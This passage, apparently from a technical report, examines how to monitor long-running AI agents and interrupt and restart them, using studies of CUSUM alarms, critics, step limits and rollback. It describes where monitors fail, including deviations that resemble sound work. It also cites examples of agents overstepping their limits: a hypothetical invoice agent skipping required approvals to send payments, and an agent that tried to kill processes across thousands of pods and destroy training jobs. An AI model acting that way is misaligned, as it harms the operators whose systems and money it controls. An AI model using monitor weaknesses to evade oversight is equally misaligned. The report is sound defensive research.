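A higher $h$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The average delay is about $h/D$, where $D$ is the average of $\ell_t$ in a deviated run and measures how much evidence each step supplies. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), the statistician Gary Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ steps. He also showed that, when false alarms are rare, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter delay in the worst case.

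To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 steps between false alarms, $h$ must be $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. For 10,000 steps, it must be about 9.2. The example monitor has a $D$ of 0.51.

| Evidence per step, $D$ | Average delay with one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Average delay with one per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 steps | 92 steps |
| 0.25 | 28 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.5 | 14 steps | 18 steps |
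| 1 | 7 steps | 9 steps |

When the signal is good ($D = 0.5$), making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five steps of delay. A weak signal is harder to compensate for. Neither threshold would usually stop the invoice agent within the 30 steps before the payments at $D = 0.1$, but both usually would at $D = 0.5$, although the average delay of 14 steps is barely short enough to prevent the note at step 75.

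The rule also allows a rough comparison between a monitor and a cap. In the earlier cost model for unnoticed deviations, the best cap gave a loss of 0.27 per step. With the same costs, a monitor with $D = 0.5$ and one false alarm per 1,000 steps would reduce the loss to about 0.09, including resets after false alarms but not the cost of running the monitor. When $D$ is about 0.05, the average delay is almost 140 steps, and the monitor does only about as well as the 157-step cap.

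### Why agents break the rule's assumptions

Both formulas assume that the readings are independent, so that each one adds new evidence. An agent's steps aren't independent, because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. If the agent writes one odd but harmless sentence, it may repeat the wording for the next twenty steps.

The monitor can make this worse if it reads the last eight steps every time, because each reading then shares seven steps with the one before it, and a single misleading passage can count eight times. In an extreme case, every reading repeats for eight steps. The eight copies of one mistaken mark then total 12.9, which exceeds both thresholds in the table. If the example monitor still marks 10 per cent of sound readings as suspicious, it will raise a false alarm after about 80 steps on average, rather than 1,000 or more.

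If the monitor read separate blocks of eight steps, the blocks wouldn't overlap, but detection could take up to seven steps longer. The threshold can instead be chosen without $e^h$, by running the monitor on many recorded runs in which nothing went wrong. Those runs need to resemble the agent's current work, because the monitor's normal readings change over the course of a task. A coding agent, for example, reads files at the start and runs tests near the end.

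The rule also needs $f_1$, the readings to expect after a deviation, but a new kind of deviation may produce different readings. If the new deviation looks more like sound work than the examples used to set up the monitor, the sum will rise more slowly than $D$ predicts and may not rise at all.

CUSUM does suit agents in another respect, because it is designed to detect lasting changes. In *Vending-Bench*, agents that went off course seldom recovered, so evidence would usually have kept accumulating until it triggered an alarm. CUSUM is poor at detecting a single harmful act, which may produce only one suspicious reading before the agent returns to normal work.

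### When the action is irreversible

For damage that builds up gradually, every step of delay costs about the same, and a slightly faster monitor is slightly better. An irreversible action adds a deadline. If the action comes $G$ steps after the deviation begins and causes a loss $L$, the expected cost of the deviation is

$$w\,E[\text{delay}] + L\,P(\text{delay} \ge G)$$

where $w$ is the damage per step, as before. The second term depends on how often the delay exceeds $G$, so a good average is not enough. A monitor that usually stops the agent in 10 steps but takes 100 in one run out of five will miss the invoice deadline in a fifth of cases.

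In the invoice example, $G$ is 30. Reducing the delay from 40 steps to 35 would prevent five steps of skipped approvals, but the three payment orders would still go out. Reducing it to 25 would prevent all three orders. The alarm at step 100 could stop a fourth order but couldn't recover the money from the first three.

The company could also extend the deadline for detection by having the harness hold every payment order for 20 steps before sending it to the bank. The orders from step 90 would still be waiting at step 110, so the same alarm at step 100 would come in time to cancel them. However, every legitimate payment would also be delayed by ten minutes.

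## False alarms and the harm of interrupting good runs

An alarm can do more than delay an agent, because the interrupted agent may abandon work it would have finished correctly. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, counted how often this happens and worked out when a monitor does more good than harm.

### Recoveries and disruptions

The agent ran the same tasks, including a set of 100 questions, once alone and once with a monitor that could interrupt it.

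| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

With the monitor, the agent solved 7 tasks it had failed without it and failed 11 it had solved, so its total fell from 58 to 54. Some of these changes may be luck, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Luck inflates both counts, but on average it does not change the difference between them.

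Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. Let $r$ be the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Recoveries then make up $pr$ of all tasks and disruptions $(1-p)d$, so the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

This is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d) > d$, so the monitor helps only if

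$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In the table, $r$ is 7/42, or 17 per cent, and $d$ is 11/58, or 19 per cent, so the threshold is 53 per cent. The agent failed only 42 per cent of the tasks on its own, which is below the threshold, so interrupting it ruined more good runs than it rescued failing ones.

### A critic with good scores and bad results

The monitor was a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a higher failure score to a random example from a failed run than to a random example from a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

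When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60 per cent, the system either rolled back the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the context. Both interventions are milder than a reset because the agent keeps most of its context. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

The tests covered three models and three benchmarks. HotPotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant with web access, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. These are the success rates, in per cent, with the critic's raw scores:

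| Benchmark | Model | Alone | With rollback | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
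| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Rollback lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by 26 points but did not lower GLM's, although the critic interrupted GLM almost as often (2.5 times per task, compared with 2.8 for MiniMax). The harm seems to have depended mainly on how each model reacted to the interruptions. On ALFWorld, where most runs fail anyway, the largest gain from rollback was 2.8 points.

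All the disruptions the researchers traced began in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It knew the answer, but the critic interrupted it, so it started a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent. An agent with hundreds of steps to go seldom has a finished answer at step one, so MiniMax's result is a poor guide to long runs, although the inequality applies to runs of any length.

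Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ in a small pilot before turning a monitor on. Their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen gave an $r$ of about 12 per cent and a $d$ of about 56 per cent. The agent's failure rate, $p$, was about 89 per cent, above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82 per cent, so the monitor should have helped. The formula gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 points. This necessarily equals the gain measured in the pilot, because the formula only rearranges the same counts. The full set of 202 tasks was a better test, and Qwen gained there too, though by less.

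The pilot's least reliable estimate is $d$, because an agent that solves about five tasks in 50 leaves few successes to disrupt. An error in $d$ would hardly have mattered here, since even a value of 80 per cent would have raised the threshold only to 87 per cent.

### How much a better predictor could help

The researchers also calculated what a perfect predictor would achieve by interrupting only the runs that were going to fail. It would cause no disruptions, so the gain would be $pr$. On HotPotQA with rollback, that gain would have been 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. They conclude that better prediction can add only a small gain. However, a perfect predictor would also have prevented MiniMax's net loss of 26 points. With 4 points of recoveries, that loss implies about 30 points of disruptions, nearly half of the tasks that MiniMax could solve alone.

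A larger critic did not provide that accuracy. The researchers trained four versions with 14 billion parameters, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's. They attribute this to the narrow range of training tasks. They did not test the larger critics in live interventions.

Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, if there were a way to always identify the better one. This approach suits answering questions and writing code, but an agent that pays invoices would pay them twice.

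On HotPotQA, Qwen solved 51 per cent of the tasks with the critic and 49 per cent in a control with random interruptions about as frequent. The difference is too small for the experiment to detect reliably. This was the most puzzling result, because a critic that can tell failing runs from successful ones 94 per cent of the time should have done much better than random interruptions.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

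One possible explanation is that such critics mostly recognise hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at the same task has the same score.

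AUROC is usually pooled across tasks, so it almost entirely compares attempts at different tasks. In the two collections where one model made every attempt, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs behind the score came from different tasks. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that read the first few turns scored 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance.

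The signal can improve later in a run. For agents built on Llama 3 models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but for a stronger coding model it stayed at about 0.50. Across 17 models, failures were harder to predict in the more capable ones. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the within-task score reached about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one.

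*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reached a similar result with seven recent models on 500 software issues. Issue difficulty alone gave an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the runs themselves scored about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once difficulty and the model's general ability were known. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) makes the same point about reasoning traces. It also shows that with one attempt per problem, a pooled AUROC compares only attempts at different problems.

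The critic's score of 0.94 was pooled across 21 test tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks could account for much of it. That would explain why the critic's timing was barely better than random.

Resetting a run is a poor response to a hard task, because a fresh attempt will probably fail too. In a hypothetical example from Shi and Assunção, a model solves easy issues 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 10 per cent. An alarm that responds to difficulty would reset runs on the hard issues and miss failures on the easy ones, which a retry would usually fix.

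These studies concern failed tasks, and a broken rule may be easier than a failure to distinguish from task difficulty. For example, paying an invoice without a required approval breaks the rule however complicated the invoice is. But a safety monitor could still make a similar mistake by reacting to the type of task, such as by flagging every run that involves payments. Developers can check for this by comparing the monitor's scores on runs of the same task that followed the rules and runs that broke them.

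### Rare deviations in long runs

Even a monitor that recognises deviations will raise mostly false alarms if deviations are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of deviated runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. In 10,000 runs, the alarms divide as follows.

| Runs that deviate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
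| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of sound runs available for it to misjudge has changed.

Serious deviations can be rarer than false alarms at any of these rates. According to the trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and had about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run would have produced at least 10,000 false alarms.

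Many monitors often flag safe runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. Depending on the combination, 39 to 58 per cent of the alarms were on safe runs. Raising the alarm threshold would not have fixed this, because true and false alarms had similar scores. The share of false alarms will be higher in ordinary use if unsafe runs are rarer there than in the test sets.

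False alarms are more likely in long runs, because a monitor that checks every step has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. Over the 200 steps of the invoice run, it is 87 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 3,900. In practice errors tend to cluster, so the same number of false alarms is spread over fewer runs.

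*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the alarm threshold for the whole run rather than for each step. The method records the highest alarm score in each past run that ended well. A threshold that only 5 per cent of those peaks exceed will interrupt about 5 per cent of similar successful runs, however often the monitor checks and however its errors cluster. To be 95 per cent confident of staying within that limit, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs, or 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds a similar limit on errors into the monitor's training.

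An alarm that correctly detects an error can also be unnecessary, because the agent may fix the error itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents corrected 55 per cent of their errors on desktop tasks and 33 per cent on web tasks without help, typically within two or three steps. A monitor could wait that long before interrupting a run over a mistyped search, but not if the next step is a payment.

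### When a violation costs more than a lost task

The inequality counts a recovery and a disruption as equal, which is reasonable for quiz questions. A safety violation may do far more damage than a lost task. Let a violation cost $k$ times as much as a disrupted run, and let $p$ now be the share of runs that would contain a violation. Intervention pays when $k\,pr > (1-p)d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{d + kr}$$

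With the ALFWorld pilot's values for $r$ and $d$, the threshold falls quickly.

| Cost of a violation relative to a lost task | Share of runs that must contain a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

A more selective monitor can be worth having even when the difference in harm between a bad run and a lost run is much smaller. Suppose 1 per cent of invoice runs would contain an unapproved payment. The monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound runs, and one in five of those interruptions ruins the run, so $d$ is 1 per cent. It catches 90 per cent of the bad runs, half of them in time, so $r$ is 45 per cent. If an unapproved payment were as harmful as a lost run, the threshold would be 2.2 per cent, above the actual rate of bad runs, and the monitor would do net harm. If the payment were ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent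 and the monitor would be worth having, even though about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false.

The argument from high stakes is therefore sound if the alarm can still prevent the harm. An alarm at step 100 has an $r$ of zero for the three payment orders that left at step 90, so no value of $k$ makes it useful. Interruptions can also cause expensive harm, as when a rollback leads the agent to pay the same invoices again. That raises the cost of a disruption and reduces $k$.

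False alarms also wear down the people who review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts while coding. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

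That check keeps $d$ low by making each interruption small. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check blocks a single action before it runs and tells the agent to find a safer way. The session stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls. If the errors were independent, about 55 per cent of sound sessions with 200 such calls would have at least one wrong block. The tool would be useless for long work if every block ended the session, but a block usually leads to one retry.

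The check has two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second, slower stage reduces wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent, measured on only 52 real cases. As a rough estimate, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile unless a missed action does more harm than about 780 wrong blocks. Most bad commands probably do less harm than that, but one that the check stopped inside Anthropic would have done more. An agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

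## A step limit and a trained monitor tested on the same coding runs

A fair comparison between a step limit and a monitor has to apply both to the same runs and let each stop the same share of good ones. Wang and colleagues compared them this way on coding agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They then tried two ways of restarting the runs that the monitor had stopped, so the study also tests how much restoration adds beyond the trigger.

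### The tasks and the runs

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the project's code, and hidden tests grade its edits (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Some, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The other tests pass from the start and must continue to pass. Developers estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of the issues would take an experienced engineer more than an hour to fix.

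The grading has known faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4 per cent of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, the tests or the description made the problem extremely hard or impossible to solve. Some runs graded as failures may therefore contain a correct fix. Nothing went wrong in those runs, so a monitor could predict the failure only by recognising the issue. A fresh attempt would probably fail the same tests.

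Wang and colleagues ran each model 11 times on every issue, with a limit of 100 steps per run. They used 350 issues for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The test results cover five runs on each test issue, or 500 runs per model.

### The monitor and its alarm rule

The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It adds at most 0.6 per cent to the estimated computation of a run. Its input includes the issue, the last eight steps, and the latest step that changed the code, which may be much older.

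A run's final result is a thin training signal, because a single yes or no has to cover up to 100 steps. The researchers therefore replayed each run's commands and ran the hidden tests on the intermediate code, which gave them the share of fail-to-pass tests that the code passed at each point. The monitor learned to estimate that share from the text alone. It also trained on pairs of runs, one successful and one failing, on the same issue and at a similar stage. Since both runs in a pair face the same issue, difficulty can't help the monitor to rank them. The quantity that training minimises is

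$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(s, y) + 0.5\,\mathrm{BCE}(\hat g, g) - 0.25 \ln \sigma(s_+ - s_-)$$

Here $s$ is the monitor's score for eventual success and $y$ is the actual result. $\hat g$ and $g$ are the estimated and measured test progress, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of the successful and failing runs in a pair. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from the truth, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

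The alarm rule works as follows.

1. From step 20 onwards, combine the predicted result, the estimated test progress and the share of the 100 steps already used into a single probability of failure.
2. Count a vote against the run whenever that probability exceeds a threshold.
3. Stop the run when the votes reach a set total or, in another version of the rule, a set number in a row.

Like CUSUM, the rule triggers only after several suspicious readings. But in the version that counts all votes, the total never falls, so good work later in the run doesn't cancel an early suspicious reading.

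The researchers calibrated the rule by setting a maximum false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs it may stop, and then finding the threshold and vote count that caught the most failing runs within that limit. They fitted these settings on the test runs themselves, which could inflate the results, but a check that used separate issues for fitting and scoring gave nearly the same figures.

### Stopping runs at equal false-alarm rates

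The study's step limit, called Duration, was calibrated in the same way, with the step count as its only input. At the 5 per cent setting, it stops a run at a length that only about 5 per cent of successful runs exceed.

Wang and colleagues also adapted the monitor from *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to save energy when agents run on laptops. The monitor uses a set of decision trees to make a prediction from the least probable tokens in each step, the length of the output and the overlap between consecutive steps. The adapted version can check throughout a run instead of only once at an early step.

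These results are for Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6 per cent of its runs when none were stopped. Tokens saved are given as a share of the total that all 500 runs would have used.

| Method | Failing runs caught at 5% false alarms | Tokens saved at 5% | Failing runs caught at 25% | Tokens saved at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor | 30.5% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| AgentStop, adapted | 21.0% | 12.5% | 54.5% | 37.2% |
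| Step limit | 19.8% | 11.4% | 50.9% | 33.7% |

At the 5 per cent setting, the monitor and the limit each stopped 16 of the 333 successful runs. The monitor caught 51 of the 167 failing runs. The limit caught 33, and the monitor also caught all but one of those. The limit did well for a rule that only counts steps, catching about two-thirds as many failing runs as the monitor at the strict setting and three-quarters as many at the loose one. It works because failing runs tend to be long. In Pham and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, a weaker model solved 18.8 per cent of the issues and never succeeded after step 60, so a cap there would not have stopped any successful runs. AgentStop barely improved on the limit, which suggests that token probabilities added little information beyond run length.

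The monitor can also stop failing runs earlier. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B at the 5 per cent setting, each method stopped 102 runs, 90 of them failing, and 83 of those failing runs were the same. But the monitor saved 15.7 per cent of the tokens, compared with 10.9 per cent for the limit. A monitor can stop a looping run at step 25, while a limit takes effect only after a run has lasted longer than nearly all the successful ones.

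The monitor was trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. After the researchers recalibrated its alarm rule, it also beat the step limit on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though by a smaller margin. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught 22.7 per cent of failing runs and saved 16.0 per cent of tokens, compared with 17.8 and 12.0 per cent for the step limit. At a rate of 25 per cent, it caught 44.8 per cent of failing runs, compared with 32.5 per cent for the step limit, but more than half of its alarms were false. AgentStop could not run on Gemini because the service does not provide token probabilities.

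The monitor and the step limit are less distinct than the table suggests, because the monitor's score includes the step count. When the researchers removed the agent's recent steps from the monitor's input, leaving little more than the issue text and the step count, it still caught 22.8 per cent of the Qwen3.6-27B failures at the strict setting and 56.3 per cent at the loose one. Including the recent steps therefore added about 8 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

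### What a cold restart recovers

Stopping a run saves tokens but doesn't complete the task, so the value of an alarm also depends on what happens after the stop. At the 25 per cent setting, the monitor stopped 194 of the 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, of which 114 were failing and 80 would have succeeded.

| After the alarm | Failing runs recovered, of 114 | Good runs lost, of 80 | Runs solved, of 500 | Change in tokens |
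|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | 0 | 80 | 253 (50.6%) | −49.0% |
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 334 (66.8%) | +18.2% |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 33 | 7 | 359 (71.8%) | +43.8% |

Without any intervention, the model solved its task in 333 runs. Cold restarts produced a net gain of one solved run, or 0.2 percentage points, and used 18.2 per cent more tokens.

The new runs succeeded in 58 of the 80 cases where the original would have succeeded (72 per cent), but in only 23 of the 114 where it would have failed (20 per cent). Since the old and new runs had only the task in common, differences between the tasks must account for nearly all of that gap. Many of the failing runs that the monitor caught were attempts at issues the model seldom solves.

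The restarts also had a fresh budget of steps. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined restarts that had to share a budget with the runs they replaced. It used 147,002 recorded coding runs to simulate stopping some runs after 20,000 tokens and replacing each with another attempt at the same issue, under a combined cap of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. Letting the first run continue was better in 216 of 224 settings, solving at least as many issues for no more tokens. In one setting with a 75,000-token cap, continuing every run solved the issue in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent when the less promising half were restarted. Each replacement had to explore the project again with less budget left to finish.

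Srinivasan and colleagues also trained their own version of the 0.6-billion-parameter monitor. At 20,000 tokens, its AUROC among runs on the same issue was 0.50, no better than chance. This casts serious doubt on whether such a monitor detects runs going wrong, but it does not directly test the original, because they left out the training on test progress and made only one check. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that the original may do better because of that training and its silence before step 20. The training can be only part of the explanation, because in a comparison on Qwen3.5-9B it raised the share of failures caught from 35.5 to 41.7 per cent at the strict setting but lowered it slightly, from 72.2 to 70.3 per cent, at the loose one.

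### Offering the old edits

In the better restart, the new run again starts from the original code and a fresh context, but it can use the old run's edits. The harness saves these as an overlay, a set of changes that is off by default. The agent can view, apply or remove the overlay without losing its own work. A note in the prompt warns that the edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and tells the agent to reproduce the bug before trying them. The overlay covers only files that existed at the start, so it leaves out any scripts the old run created.

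This raised the success rate by 5.2 points. Compared with a cold restart, the overlay recovered 10 more failing runs and lost 15 fewer good ones. Most of its advantage therefore came from good runs stopped by false alarms, probably because a good run has often written part of a correct fix by the time an alarm stops it. By the earlier inequality between recoveries and disruptions, the overlay lowers the failure rate above which intervention helps from about 32 per cent to about 10 per cent.

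Wang and colleagues chose edits over a written summary because they expected a summary to lead the new agent to adopt the old run's faulty reasoning along with its findings. The new agent can test an edit by running the code, but a written diagnosis may sound right even when it is mistaken. This argument is plausible, but they report no comparison of the two, so the results support offering edits over offering nothing, not over offering a summary.

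Each additional solved run took about 5.6 times as many tokens as the average solved run did without restarts. Part of the extra token use comes from letting runs continue after an alarm. The agent may be halfway through a change, so the harness waits for its next edit and then until five steps have passed without another. When the researchers stopped runs at the alarm instead, they lost 15 of the 80 good runs, compared with 7 when they waited.

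The overlay added 3 to 4 points on the other two models that the researchers restarted, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B. It beat a cold restart on both, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The tests also treat five runs on the same issue as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

For comparison, the researchers tested advice without a reset, using SWE-PRM, a 2025 method in which a stronger model (here Claude Sonnet 4) reads the run and adds corrections to the agent's prompt. The success rate rose by 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, about as much as with the overlay. It fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B, where the advice turned 24 failures into successes but 40 successes into failures. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from chance.

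Nobody restarted the runs that the step limit stopped, so the limit and the monitor have not been fully compared. At the 25 per cent setting, the limit stopped 85 failing and 79 good runs. If the overlay had worked equally well on these runs, the gain would have been very roughly 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the monitor's. It might have been smaller, since the limit acts later, or larger, since a longer run leaves more edits for the restarted run to inherit.

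### Failed tasks and broken rules

The study used one benchmark and one harness, mini-swe-agent. The monitor learned only from test results, so its training did not teach it to flag an agent that fixed a bug by reading a forbidden file. A company that wanted to detect such violations would need training runs in which they were labeled.

The step limit may transfer even less well. It catches failing coding runs because they are long, but the invoice agent saves a step each time it skips an approval. Its bad runs could well be shorter than its good ones, in which case a limit set just above the length of good runs would miss them all. The agent would still need a step limit to contain the damage, but the savings in this study are weak evidence of how well a limit does that.

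Every run also took place in an isolated copy of a project, where a restart could restore the original code and nothing had reached the outside world. This made it safe to let an agent keep working after an alarm so that its edits could settle. The invoice agent, however, changes its spreadsheet every few steps, so waiting for five steps without an edit might take most of the run, and more payment orders could go out in the meantime.

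## How far back to go and what the new run should inherit

Once a cap or an alarm has stopped a run, the harness must choose where the next one starts. Restoring a recent checkpoint keeps most of the work but may also keep the mistake. An older checkpoint is more likely to exclude the mistake, but going back to it discards sound work and whatever the agent learned from failing. In the invoice example, the checkpoint from step 50 is better than the one from step 80 because the deviation began at step 60, but a harness seldom has that information.

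The harness must also decide about each layer of state separately, because the files may be sound when the context is not, or vice versa.

### Where mistakes entered 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also the source of the earlier case of the renamed chat account, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the mistakes that caused them. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. An instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record. The most important field was the origin, the earliest mistake whose consequences led to the failure.

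In the Who&When runs, the original mistake came a median of 18 per cent of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67 per cent of the run later. In a 200-step run, that would be a mistake at about step 36 and a visible failure about 134 steps later. A harness that keeps only its latest 20 checkpoints might by then have none from before the mistake.

Noticing a problem rarely led to a repair. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 per cent), and 34 runs contained some response, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had misled it, so the same loop came back in a different form. The sample makes these responses look worse than they are because it contains only failed runs, and a response that removed the whole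 fault would probably have saved the run.

Claude also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. In some runs, for example, a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the question, so restoring a team member to an earlier step would only have returned it to the wrong question. If the invoice company had left the approval rule out of its instructions, every checkpoint would lack it too, and someone would have to correct the instructions before restarting.

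In 68 of the 95 old runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. A reviewer who found that evidence could pass it to the new run as a correction.

These are a language model's judgments about what would have happened. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any of the agents, and they do not report having human annotators check the records. The 56 may also be too high, because most agents choose their words partly at random, so an agent restored to the moment before a bad decision may decide differently.

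### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did rerun the agents. They define the value of a run after $t$ steps as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $B$ is the total number of steps allowed. To estimate it, they rebuilt the files and the context as they stood at step $t$, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it passed the task's tests.

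The agent was Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, and the researchers measured the value along 47 of the failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. In one of these runs, on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent ran a file search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from just before the search succeeded, compared with none of 32 from just after it. Restoring a checkpoint from just before step 6 would therefore give the agent roughly a 28 per cent chance of success, while restoring one from just after it would give the agent almost no chance.

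The largest drop in value came a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit, and four-fifths of the steps responsible only read something. The agent had adopted a wrong explanation before changing any of the project's files, so rolling back the files alone would have changed nothing. After the largest drop, a median of six more steps passed before the point of no return, where the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 15 per cent.

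Of the 47 runs, 30 had no single step to return to because the value declined over several steps, none of which accounted for half of the loss.

The researchers then calculated what a harness would gain by abandoning a run at various points and starting again from nothing with the steps that remained. A fresh start is worthwhile when

$$R(x, B - t) > V(h_t)$$

where $R(x, b)$ is the chance that a new run at task $x$ succeeds within $b$ steps. They set the restart point at the first step where the advantage reached 10 percentage points.

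| When the harness starts again | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 57% |
| At the largest drop in value | 56% |
| At the point of no return | 53% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |
| At the first mistake named by a language model | 36% to 41% |

Restarting every run at step 10 lowers the success rate because it replaces good and bad runs alike with new ones that have ten fewer steps. Four OpenAI models did no better when they read the runs and named the first mistake in each. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models named and found no drop in value at 64. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, such a test can easily miss a drop of 10 points, but only four steps showed a drop of 20 points or more. The two newest models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs, so a harness that acted on their answers would often have thrown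 away good work.

This result weakens the 95-run study, which relied on the same kind of judgment. When Claude Opus 5.5 labelled some of the coding runs, the value did not drop at 9 of the 12 labels tested. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of 10. But both studies found that runs usually go wrong in their first third.

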